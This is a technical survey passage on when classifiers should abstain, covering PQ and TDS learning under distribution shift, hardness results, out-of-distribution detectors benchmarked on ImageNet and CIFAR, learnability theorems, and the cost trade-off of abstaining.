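Both methods abstain because rules that fit the training data disagree about an input's label. An example with threshold rules on a line shows how this differs from abstaining because an input is unfamiliar.

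Suppose every rule in F gives label 1 below some threshold and label 2 above it. The class 1 training examples lie between −3 and 1.4, and the class 2 examples lie between 1.6 and 6. The threshold must be between 1.4 and 1.6, so only inputs in that gap have uncertain labels. At c = 0.1, min-max abstention rejects test inputs that could be on the wrong side of h's threshold.

An input at x = 10 is far from all the training data, but every rule that fits the data gives it label 2. Abstaining could only add to the loss, so the method answers 2. This is correct if the threshold assumption holds. If the input belongs to a third class, the answer is wrong, and the theorem does not apply because no rule in F gives the true label.

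The guarantee assumes covariate shift and doesn't cover new classes, which can push the average loss far above the bound. Suppose 10% of test inputs belong to a new class near x = 10 and the rest come from P. The total variation distance is then 0.1. With c = 0.1, d = 1 and n = 100,000, the bound would be about 0.0104. But the method answers all the new inputs wrongly, so its average loss is at least 0.1.

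Whether an illness counts as a new class depends on the labels. The theory covers COVID-19 if the software sorts scans into normal and abnormal, because a scan with signs of the disease is correctly labeled abnormal. The theory doesn't apply if the software has to name the disease and COVID-19 is not one of its labels.

Straight lines in a plane that all separate the training data can still classify distant inputs differently. In a noise-free version of the clinic, every patient with disease 1 has a marker level of at most 11, and every patient with disease 2 has a level of at least 13. The records cover temperatures from 36 to 38 °C. A line that separates the two groups can tilt, as long as it stays between levels 11 and 13 over that range. If the records fill the whole range, the steepest such line rises or falls by one marker unit per degree.

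| Temperature | Marker levels in dispute |
|---|---|
| 37 °C | 11 to 13 |
| 41 °C | 8 to 16 |
| 370 (the typing error) | −321 to 345 |

Min-max abstention would therefore abstain on a single feverish patient with a marker level of 13, and on the mistyped reading at any plausible marker level. But at 41 °C it would still predict disease 2 for a patient with a marker level of 17, even if that patient had the third disease. It abstains on the first patient because the boundary between diseases 1 and 2 is uncertain at 41 °C, not because the patient might have a third disease.

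A developer can make the method more cautious by choosing a larger family. If F also allows class 2 to end at some upper limit, the method abstains at x = 10 because rules that fit the training data give different labels there, but it also abstains on genuine members of class 2 above 6. The developer can't tell from the training data which family is right, so the guarantee depends on a judgement about how far each rule extends.

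Both theorems also require a rule in F that is never wrong. In the original clinic, even the best rule is wrong for about 2.3% of patients. Goldwasser and colleagues studied problems where some rule in F has an error of at most η on both the training and test distributions. They proved that no learner can guarantee, for all such problems, that its error on Q and its abstention rate on P both stay below √(η/8). For η = 2.3%, this limit is 5.4%.

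### Rejecting by density ratio

A learner that knows how common each input is under P and Q can do without a family of rules. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed conservative classifiers, which reject inputs by their density ratio. Suppose a classifier answers only where Q(x) is at most k times P(x). If the chance of error at each x is the same in use as in training, the share of test inputs it answers wrongly is at most

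$$\int_{Q\le kP} e(x)\,Q(x)\,dx\;\le\;k\int e(x)\,P(x)\,dx\;=\;k\,R_P$$

It also abstains on less than 1/k of inputs from P, because inputs more than k times as common under Q as under P can't make up a larger share of P. For the clinic's original model, which has a validation error of 2.3%, setting k = 5 limits test errors to 11.5% and abstentions on ordinary patients to 20%. These limits hold for any type of classifier, even one that gets some training inputs wrong.

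This rule would reject x = 10 in the earlier example with a broad third class, because that input is almost four million times as common in the test data as in the training data. But it would accept patients who have the third disease but ordinary readings, and the error bound does not cover them.

The main difficulty is that the learner rarely knows the density ratio. Kalai and Kanade's method does not need it, yet they prove that its expected cost is also at most

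$$c\int \max\bigl(Q(x)-kP(x),\,0\bigr)\,dx+\frac{2dk\,\lg(3n)}{n}$$

for any k of at least 1. The first term is the cost of abstaining only on the part of Q that exceeds k times P, which a learner could do if it knew both distributions. Setting k = 1 gives the bound with the total variation distance.

A larger k can give a much better bound. If P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Q between 0 and ½, the total variation distance is ½. With c = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 0.054. No input is more than twice as common under Q as under P, so setting k = 2 removes the first term and lowers the bound to about 0.007. The learner gets this guarantee without knowing the densities, but only if F contains the true rule.

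### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A clinic may have to answer for each patient before the next one arrives, so it can't wait for a batch of test inputs. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty studied this situation in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). Ordinary inputs come from P, but an adversary can insert others. The learner sees the correct label after each round. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

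Threshold rules show why it matters that abstentions on inserted inputs are not counted against the learner. If the learner must always answer, the adversary can make it wrong in every round by choosing inputs in the gap between the highest known member of class 1 and the lowest known member of class 2. Abstaining in the gap prevents all errors, and each label the learner then sees makes the gap smaller. After t ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input falls in the gap with probability at most 2/(t + 1). Over 100,000 ordinary inputs, the learner abstains on at most about 24 of them on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

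For more flexible families, abstaining on every disputed input would again reject too much. Goel and colleagues designed a learner whose number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension, but it works only if P is known. They removed this requirement for families with a VC dimension of 1. The theory still requires the correct label of every inserted input to come from a rule in F, so it doesn't cover new classes either.

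The problem is different when a program's own actions affect the inputs it receives next. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, and one mistake can take it into situations that the expert never faced. Work from 2026 on selective imitation learning applies abstention to this setting.

### Rejecting a whole test set

In testable distribution shift (TDS) learning, the learner receives the same data as in PQ learning but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have error of at most τ on Q. It must accept, with high probability, when Q is the same as P. It may reject any other Q, even one on which its classifier would have been accurate.

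A PQ learner can easily do a TDS learner's job by counting the test inputs it abstains on and rejecting the whole set if there are too many. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution P also yields an efficient PQ learner. This direction looks much harder, because a TDS learner that rejects a hospital's data doesn't identify which patients are unfamiliar.

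The construction starts by running the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier has low error on Q and there is no need to abstain. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the m test inputs it received and a sample from P. One can then start with m inputs from P and replace them one at a time with inputs from Q. The chance of acceptance falls between the first set and the last, so at least one replacement accounts for at least 1/m of the fall. Fixing the other inputs at that step gives a test for single inputs that distinguishes P from Q slightly better than chance.

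The construction uses many such weak tests to sort inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again within each region. It stops dividing a region in one of three cases:

- The TDS learner accepts, so its classifier can answer there.
- The region contains almost no inputs from P, so abstaining there hardly affects the abstention rate on P.
- The region contains almost no inputs from Q, so even wrong answers there add few test errors.

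The proof shows that the two tasks are equally hard up to a polynomial factor, but it does not provide a practical program. For a TDS learner that needs 1,000 examples, the proof guarantees single-input tests that are better than chance by only about one in a million, so the sorting procedure would have millions of layers.

### How much computation is needed?

Rejectron and min-max abstention both rely on a program that, given any dataset, finds the rule in F that makes the fewest errors on it. Finding that rule is NP-hard even for some simple families, so an efficient program for it would settle the open question of whether P equals NP (where P is a class of problems, not the training distribution). Developers can use ordinary training software instead, but then they lose the theoretical guarantee. For linear regression, where the learner predicts a number, Kalai and Kanade found a version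 of min-max abstention that runs in polynomial time.

No other algorithm is likely to avoid the difficulty completely. Halfspaces are rules with a flat boundary, like those that logistic regression produces. Klivans and colleagues used their equivalence and earlier results on halfspaces to show that, if P is unrestricted, TDS learning of halfspaces with error τ is at least as hard as ordinary learning of rules that combine about 1/τ halfspaces and give label 1 only where all of them do. According to *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026), it is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn such a combination of even two halfspaces for every P.

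Conjunctions are rules that give label 1 when every feature on a list is present. Similarly, PQ learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, which give label 1 when at least one of several such lists is fully present. Theorists have looked for an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas for decades, and most believe that there is none. These results are evidence that efficient PQ learning is difficult, but they don't prove that it is impossible.

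Several results from late 2026 changed what theorists can assume about hard problems. In October, 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was about a puzzle in which many switches must be set to satisfy rules that each name three switches. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the number of switches.

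The refutation removed the support for some lower bounds in learning theory. For example, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) assumed a randomised version of the hypothesis to prove that learning certain logical formulas takes more than polynomial time. But the hardness results for PQ and TDS learning do not assume the hypothesis, and a faster-than-exponential algorithm may still take more than polynomial time.

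The strongest evidence that combinations of many halfspaces are hard to learn comes from cryptography and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems without that structure. Other findings in the release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The halfspace results use unstructured lattices, so their assumptions still stand.

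### Easier training data and label queries

Efficient TDS learners do exist for halfspaces if the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and they need no assumption about Q. The equivalence with PQ learning does not automatically extend to this case, because the construction behind it divides the inputs into regions, and a bell curve restricted to one region is no longer a bell curve. Researchers have found separate PQ learners for some families with such training data.

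Even with bell-curve training data, slightly richer families can be hard to learn. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of two halfspaces. They considered statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages measured with limited precision. They proved that such an algorithm needs either an exponential number of averages or a precision finer than D raised to a power of about −1/τ², where D is the number of measurements per input and τ is the permitted error. Halving τ therefore roughly quadruples the exponent. This lower bound doesn't depend on unproved assumptions, but it doesn't rule out algorithms that use the data in other ways.

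A learner can also avoid the difficulty by requesting labels. Klivans and colleagues proved that if a learner can obtain the correct label of any input it chooses before it receives the test set, it can PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time for every P and Q.

For a boundary through the origin, the learner gets labels for random points drawn from a bell curve, with 1 for one side and −1 for the other. It multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. The average points in a direction nearly perpendicular to the boundary. The learner labels only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty can't change the label.

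Some training distributions put nearly all their inputs close to the boundary, so this would reject too many of them. The algorithm rescales the training inputs so that a reasonable share lie farther away, learns to answer those, and repeats this with the rest. Apart from a small chance that the whole procedure fails, every answer it gives is correct, whatever Q is.

The method needs labels for inputs that may not exist. The clinic would have to find out which disease a patient with a marker level of 13 and a temperature of 41 °C has, though it may never have seen such a patient. For a photograph classifier, a randomly chosen input would usually look like noise, which a person could not label meaningfully. If the correct label for one of the clinic's inputs were "neither disease", the assumption behind all these guarantees would be false.

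## How well do detectors of unfamiliar inputs work on neural networks?

None of the guarantees for arbitrary test inputs covers new classes. To handle new classes, developers of neural networks usually add a detector, a formula that uses numbers from the trained network to score how familiar an input is. The system abstains when the score is low. In general, no theorem guarantees that a detector will catch a given share of unfamiliar inputs, so researchers compare detectors on benchmarks.

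### Five scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. This is the model's confidence under another name, so a threshold on it is Chow's rule.

The energy score uses the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$E(x)=\log\sum_{k}e^{\ell_k}$$

Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, but their energy scores are 2.4 and −7.6. Lowering every class score by the same amount therefore lowers the energy score but leaves confidence unchanged. If each class score were the logarithm of π_k f_k(x), the energy score would be the logarithm of the density of x, and the clinic's feverish patient would score 32 lower than the same patient at 37 °C. But training on labels gives no reason to expect such scores, because adding the same number to every class score changes neither the probabilities nor the fit. In a ReLU network, the largest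 class score can also grow without limit as the input moves along a ray, and the energy score grows with it.

Two other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers φ(x) from which its last layer computes the class scores. Common image networks have between 512 and 2,048 features. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from φ(x) to the nearest class average μ_k:

$$D(x)=\min_k\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\varphi(x)-\mu_k)$$

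Σ describes how the features vary and correlate within a class, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs vary little. With the clinic's two readings as features, the squared distance is 1 for a patient with a marker level of 13 at 37 °C and 65 for a patient with the same marker level at 41 °C. On neural networks, the original version often misses unfamiliar inputs whose features are all small, and Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak signals. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) fixes this by first rescaling every feature vector to the same length.

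The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training example. It doesn't assume that classes form bell curves, but it requires storing training features, and its performance can depend heavily on how many are stored. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested it on an ImageNet network and found an AUROC of 0.778 with features stored from all the training images and 0.448, worse than guessing, with features from 1% of them.

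The fifth score comes from a generative model and does not need a classifier. Generative models learn to produce new examples like the training data, and many also provide a density p(x). The score is log p(x) or an approximation of it.

### From a score to a decision

To set a threshold t, a developer computes the score for held-out familiar inputs and picks the value that 95% of them exceed. As in the conformal test that pools all diagnoses, this requires no unfamiliar examples and limits false alarms to about 5%. The share of unfamiliar inputs that get through depends on their density G:

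$$\text{FPR@95}=P_{x\sim G}\bigl(\text{score}(x)\ge t\bigr)$$

Benchmarks estimate this share with images from classes outside the training data. They usually also report the AUROC, which summarises how well the scores rank familiar and unfamiliar inputs without setting a threshold, and which can look more reassuring. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the detector accepts 25% of unfamiliar inputs at this threshold when the AUROC is 0.95, and 59% when it is 0.84.

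OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, separates new classes that are close to the training classes from distant ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the benchmark's collections. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, photographs from CIFAR-10 count as close and handwritten digits as distant. For one trained on ImageNet, the close collections are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the distant ones are iNaturalist (pictures of plants), Textures and OpenImage-O.

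### Close and distant new classes

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, ran eleven detectors on 11 ImageNet networks. The table gives averages for five of them.

| Score | Close classes, AUROC | Close classes, FPR@95 | Distant classes, AUROC | Distant classes, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.772 | 73% | 0.852 | 54% |
| Energy | 0.718 | 73% | 0.785 | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 77% | 0.897 | 44% |
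| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 | 64% | 0.923 | 34% |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 60% | 0.938 | 29% |

Lee and Kang's own score, VarRatio, divides the distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all classes. The score is based on the idea that a familiar input is near one class and far from most others, while an unfamiliar one is roughly equally far from all of them. The nearest-neighbour results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose k using the test images.

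Even the best of these detectors accepts most images from close new classes. In OpenOOD's 2024 results for ResNet-50, an older network, nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than confidence on distant classes (0.902 against 0.852) but a lower one on close classes (0.711 against 0.760). The newer scores do better than confidence on both close and distant classes for ImageNet. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, however, confidence still does better on close classes, with an AUROC of 0.781 against 0.765 for VarRatio.

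Detectors work much better on some collections when the network is stronger. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a network that classifies 91.5% of ImageNet images correctly. For each collection, the table gives the result of the best detector, but a developer could not have known in advance which detector that would be.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR@95 |
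|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last collection, which is new, consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled "electric ray". The people who first labelled ImageNet mislabelled these images, so they are harder to detect than images of a typical new class. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector cannot succeed merely by recognising another photographer's style or another website's image processing.

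### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that refining the scores won't solve the problem. Scores computed from class probabilities measure uncertainty about which known label is right, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training features, but neither measures the probability that an input came from another distribution. They add that training a network only to tell known classes apart doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

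In one demonstration, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks correctly classified 95% of new images from those classes. But when the Mahalanobis score was used to detect dogs, its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from vehicles using features that dogs share, and the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

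Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three collections of unfamiliar images. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Thresholds on three other scores computed from the networks' outputs, including energy, each accepted over 60%. The rates varied widely between networks. When the largest class score was used as the detector, a ResNet-50 accepted 80% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes similar to the familiar ones, while the largest network accepted 45%.

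The scores can also make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network's confidence is low. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. A system might reasonably abstain on them because they are ambiguous, even though they are familiar.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the error any feature-based score could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real developer could not do without knowing which unfamiliar images would appear. They treat its remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible because it comes from features that do not differ between the two groups. For ImageNet-OOD, this error was above 5% even with their largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the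 internet. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a curved boundary might separate features that a linear classifier cannot. Earlier layers might also retain information that is missing from the last layer's features.

A second source of error, irrelevant features, often mattered more. Most features don't help distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar image from familiar ones, and they add noise to the distance. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which combinations of features to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants.

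Experiments by Lee and Kang support this diagnosis. They trained a linear detector on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images from either the same unfamiliar collection or one not used in training.

| Training data of the network | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, unseen collection | FPR@95, same collection | FPR@95, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 5% | 35% |
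| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 26% | 80% |

The features contain most of the information needed to recognise each collection, but a developer doesn't know which features will matter for the next unfamiliar input. On CIFAR-100, the detector did worse on unseen collections than VarRatio, which uses no unfamiliar images and scored 0.808 on the same test. Tuning a single number on a validation collection did not cause this kind of loss.

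One of Li and colleagues' examples is less convincing evidence against these scores. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a second collection based on image captions. Because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, the change is a covariate shift, and accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model then labels it wrongly. Li and colleagues themselves recommend that developers decide whether a model should cope with a shift or flag it.

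### Ensembles, an extra class and outlier data

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies, Bayesian methods and ensembles. Both become more certain as familiar data accumulate, as the clinic's averaged model did. Li and colleagues argue that if this uncertainty measured the chance of an outlier, a large enough training set would imply that outliers don't exist. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, it became worse at detecting other images, approaching the performance of a single set of weights. They expect ensembles to have the same limitation but did not test one in this experiment.

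A more direct remedy is to add an "other" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network put bottles and cans into "other", since they resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Rudner and Toner's postcode reader would have the same problem with a "none of the above" option.

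Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y=k\mid x')\Bigr]$$

Outlier exposure resembles training on noise but uses photographs instead. For a CIFAR-10 network, it improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on shifted images of the ten known classes, such as corrupted versions, by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. It is therefore a poor choice for a system that receives many blurred or badly lit images of familiar things and few images of new classes.

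### Likelihood under a generative model

The chance that an input x is an outlier depends on the ratio G(x)/P(x), where G is the density of outliers and P is the density of training inputs. A generative model estimates P(x), which a classifier does not, but it doesn't estimate G(x). The feverish patient's tiny density under both known diseases is therefore not enough to determine the chance that the patient is an outlier.

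Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, x. Familiar inputs follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow N(2,1). The detector uses a model N(μ,1) of the familiar inputs and treats inputs with a low density under that model as unfamiliar. The best fit, μ = 0, ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. Setting μ = −1 fits the familiar inputs worse but raises the AUROC to 0.919. As μ goes to minus infinity, the fit becomes arbitrarily bad and the AUROC approaches 0.921, the highest possible value. This happens because the logarithm of the true density ratio is 2x − 2, so the ideal detector ranks inputs by x alone, and a model centred far to the left ranks them in nearly the same way.

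The example shows that a better model of familiar inputs can be a worse detector, but it isn't a reason to prefer a bad model. If the unfamiliar inputs followed N(−2,1) instead, the accurate model would still have an AUROC of 0.855, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 for the model centred at −1 and to 0.079 for the one centred far to the left. The accurate density is a reasonable compromise when the modeller doesn't know which side the outliers will be on.

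Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They described the features of ImageNet photographs with one bell curve per class, then deliberately made the shape of the curves less accurate. As the fit got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, was trained on ImageNet and detected plants fairly well but textures very poorly. It could often reconstruct texture images from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

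High density can also be a poor sign of familiarity when an input has many measurements. Suppose each of 1,000 independent measurements follows N(0,1). The density is highest where all of them are zero, yet almost every real input lies about 32 standard deviations from that point. A detector based on density would give an all-zero input the best possible score, even though inputs like it almost never occur. A detector could instead flag inputs at an unusual distance from the centre, but Li and colleagues point out that it would be equally natural to check the average of the 1,000 measurements, and the all-zero input has a typical average.

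What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the user. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with each breed equally common within its species. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would rate any dog as 100 times rarer than any cat. That rating would be correct but useless to someone who wants to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

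### What newer methods add

The detector in *CORE* uses information that the class scores discard. It splits an input's features into a part parallel to the predicted class's weights and a residual perpendicular to them. The class score depends only on the parallel part. Suppose the class's weights are (1, 0). Inputs with features (3, 4) and (3, −4) both get a class score of 3, but their residuals point in opposite directions. If the residuals of the class's training examples typically point upwards, the second input is suspicious.

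Yang, Kim and Bahk measure how closely the residual's direction matches the average direction for the predicted class, put this measure and the energy score on a common scale, and add the two. About 13 training images per class are enough to estimate the average direction. The next table shows averages over five networks, each tested on eight unfamiliar collections.

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
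| Confidence | 0.792 | 71.0% |
| Energy | 0.806 | 66.3% |
| Mahalanobis with rescaled features | 0.836 | 62.2% |
| ComboOOD (Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours) | 0.805 | 58.7% |
| CORE | 0.849 | 59.2% |

CORE had the highest AUROC on all three ImageNet networks, and its lowest result on any network was 0.808. The scores of many other methods vary more from network to network. One method, which sets weak features to zero, scored 0.837 on a ResNet-50 but 0.368 on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. So a developer can't assume that a detector will perform as well on another network as it did in published tests.

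CORE improves detection modestly, but at the usual threshold it still accepts more than half of unfamiliar images on average. Li and colleagues' objection also applies to CORE because the residual comes from the same features, so if dogs and cats have the same features, they also have the same residuals. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, CORE scored 0.774 at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, which count as close to the training data. The energy score alone did slightly better, at 0.792.

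Broad pretraining, which means training a network on a large and varied dataset before teaching it the task, addresses the objection more directly. A network that has seen many kinds of object is more likely to have features that separate a new class from the known ones. Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps, but they found that detection improved sharply when the pretraining images included the classes later used as unfamiliar. That gain is useful if those classes turn up in practice, but it overstates how well the network would handle something truly new. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best detector accepted 80.2% of the images with a ResNet-50 and 64.4% with DINOv3, which has about 260 times as many weights.

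Developers can also detect unfamiliar inputs with models that match images to text. A developer gives the model the names of the known classes and a list of other things that might appear, then scores an image by the known names' share of its total similarity to all the names. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists on Fi-ImageNet-1k, averaging over eight models.

| List of other names | FPR@95 |
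|---|---|
| None (best score from the known names alone) | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar images | 13.8% |

As the last row shows, these models can recognise most of the unfamiliar objects when given the right names, so the main obstacle is predicting which objects will turn up. That row is not a usable detector, because the names would not be known in advance. Classes less similar to the training classes are much easier for such models. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 61% of the images in NINCO but only 18% of those in Textures.

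Detectors do fairly well on classes very different from those in the training data, so one can be useful to a clinic that mainly wants to catch photographs of the wrong body part. This is little evidence that the same detector would catch a new disease that resembles a known one.

### What can be learned from familiar inputs alone

The difficulty is partly mathematical. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) and its extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), study a learner that gets only n labelled training examples. Unlike a PQ learner, it sees no test inputs, and the test data may contain new classes. The learner must produce a rule that gives each input either a known label or the label "OOD".

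Fang and colleagues call a training distribution together with a distribution of unfamiliar inputs a domain. The learner knows which domains are possible but not which one it is in. Detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[R(A(S))\bigr]-\inf_{h\in H}R(h)\le\delta_n,\qquad \delta_n\to 0$$

for every possible domain, with the same δ_n for all of them. Here S is the training set, R is the average loss on the test data, and H is the family of rules that the algorithm may choose from. The algorithm doesn't have to be perfect. With enough data, it only has to do almost as well as the best rule in H.

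Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if every domain is allowed, unless all the rules in H flag exactly the same inputs. The cause is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2,1). If half the test inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule flags everything above x = 1. If only 1% are, it flags everything above about 3.3. The training data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that sees only those data can't find the right cut-off for both. Measuring success by AUROC removes the dependence on the share of outliers, but Fang and colleagues prove that learning is impossible even then. The best ranking still depends on where the outliers lie, as it did when their mean moved from 2 to −2.

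Ruling out overlap does not make detection learnable for most practical families of rules, because outliers could still lie in too many places between or beyond the training examples. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all domains without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. A guarantee that holds only for a large enough training set may therefore require more images than anyone could collect.

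A more useful result applies when a developer considers only finitely many training distributions and inputs stay within fixed limits. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, a single rule in H can come arbitrarily close to being both the best for familiar inputs and the best at flagging unfamiliar ones. The same rule must do this under every distribution of outliers that the developer considers possible. The clinic could meet this condition if every new disease caused a fever and the known diseases never did, but not if a new disease might produce the same readings as disease 2. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations call for different algorithms.

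Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for assumptions that make detection possible. They proved that ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even if the amount of data needed may differ between domains. This weaker goal is achievable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of limited size, the same amount of data is enough for every domain.

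The algorithm for this case amounts to a nearest-neighbour score with threshold τ, since it accepts an input only if a training example lies within τ of it. Under the assumption, such an input can't be an outlier, so the algorithm never accepts an outlier. With few training examples, it also rejects many familiar inputs, but it rejects fewer as the examples fill in the region where familiar inputs occur. If each input consists of many measurements, filling that region can take an enormous amount of data. For example, if the range of each measurement is ten steps of size τ, two measurements give 100 cells to fill, and 20 measurements give 10^20.

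## When is no prediction better than an imperfect one?

A detector as cautious as Garov and Chaudhuri's can abstain on many inputs that resemble the training data, leaving someone else to handle them. This can do more harm than the errors that abstaining prevents.

### The arithmetic of rare outliers

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1% are outliers. A detector flags 95% of the outliers and 5% of the familiar inputs, and the classifier abstains on everything the detector flags. It therefore abstains on 950 outliers and 4,950 familiar inputs, so only 16% of the inputs it abstains on are outliers.

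Assume for now that the classifier is right on every familiar input and wrong on every outlier, and that a person reviews each abstention and always gets it right. Without the detector, the classifier makes 1,000 errors. The detector prevents 950 of them, leaving 50, but requires 5,900 reviews. Using it is therefore worthwhile if an error is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a review. In Chow's rule, this means c must be below 0.16, the chance that the classifier is wrong on a flagged input.

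For other shares of outliers, ε, the break-even cost of an error, measured in reviews, is

$$1+\frac{0.05}{0.95}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Share of outliers | Abstentions | Outliers among them | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 0.2% | 527 reviews |
| 0.1% | 5,090 | 1.9% | 54 reviews |
| 1% | 5,900 | 16% | 6.2 reviews |
| 5% | 9,500 | 50% | 2 reviews |
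| 20% | 23,000 | 83% | 1.2 reviews |

The detector, its AUROC and its FPR@95 are the same in every row. A developer therefore needs an estimate of how common outliers will be, as well as benchmark results, to decide whether to use a detector. This detector is also better than most real ones. The best average score in Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests let through 60% of images from close new classes at the same rate of false alarms. At that rate, a detector would catch 400 of the 1,000 outliers, and the break-even point would rise to about 13 reviews.

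Choosing the threshold matters as much as deciding whether to use a detector. If the scores of familiar inputs and outliers follow bell curves with the same spread, a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of familiar inputs still catches 83% of the outliers, with 1,822 abstentions. The original threshold catches 118 more outliers but requires 4,078 more reviews, or about 35 for each additional outlier. Suppose one error is as bad as ten reviews. The total burden, measured in reviews, is then 10,000 without a detector, 6,400 at the original threshold and about 3,500 at the stricter one. A developer who checked only that ten is more than 6.2 would be right to use the detector, but could easily use it at the wrong threshold.

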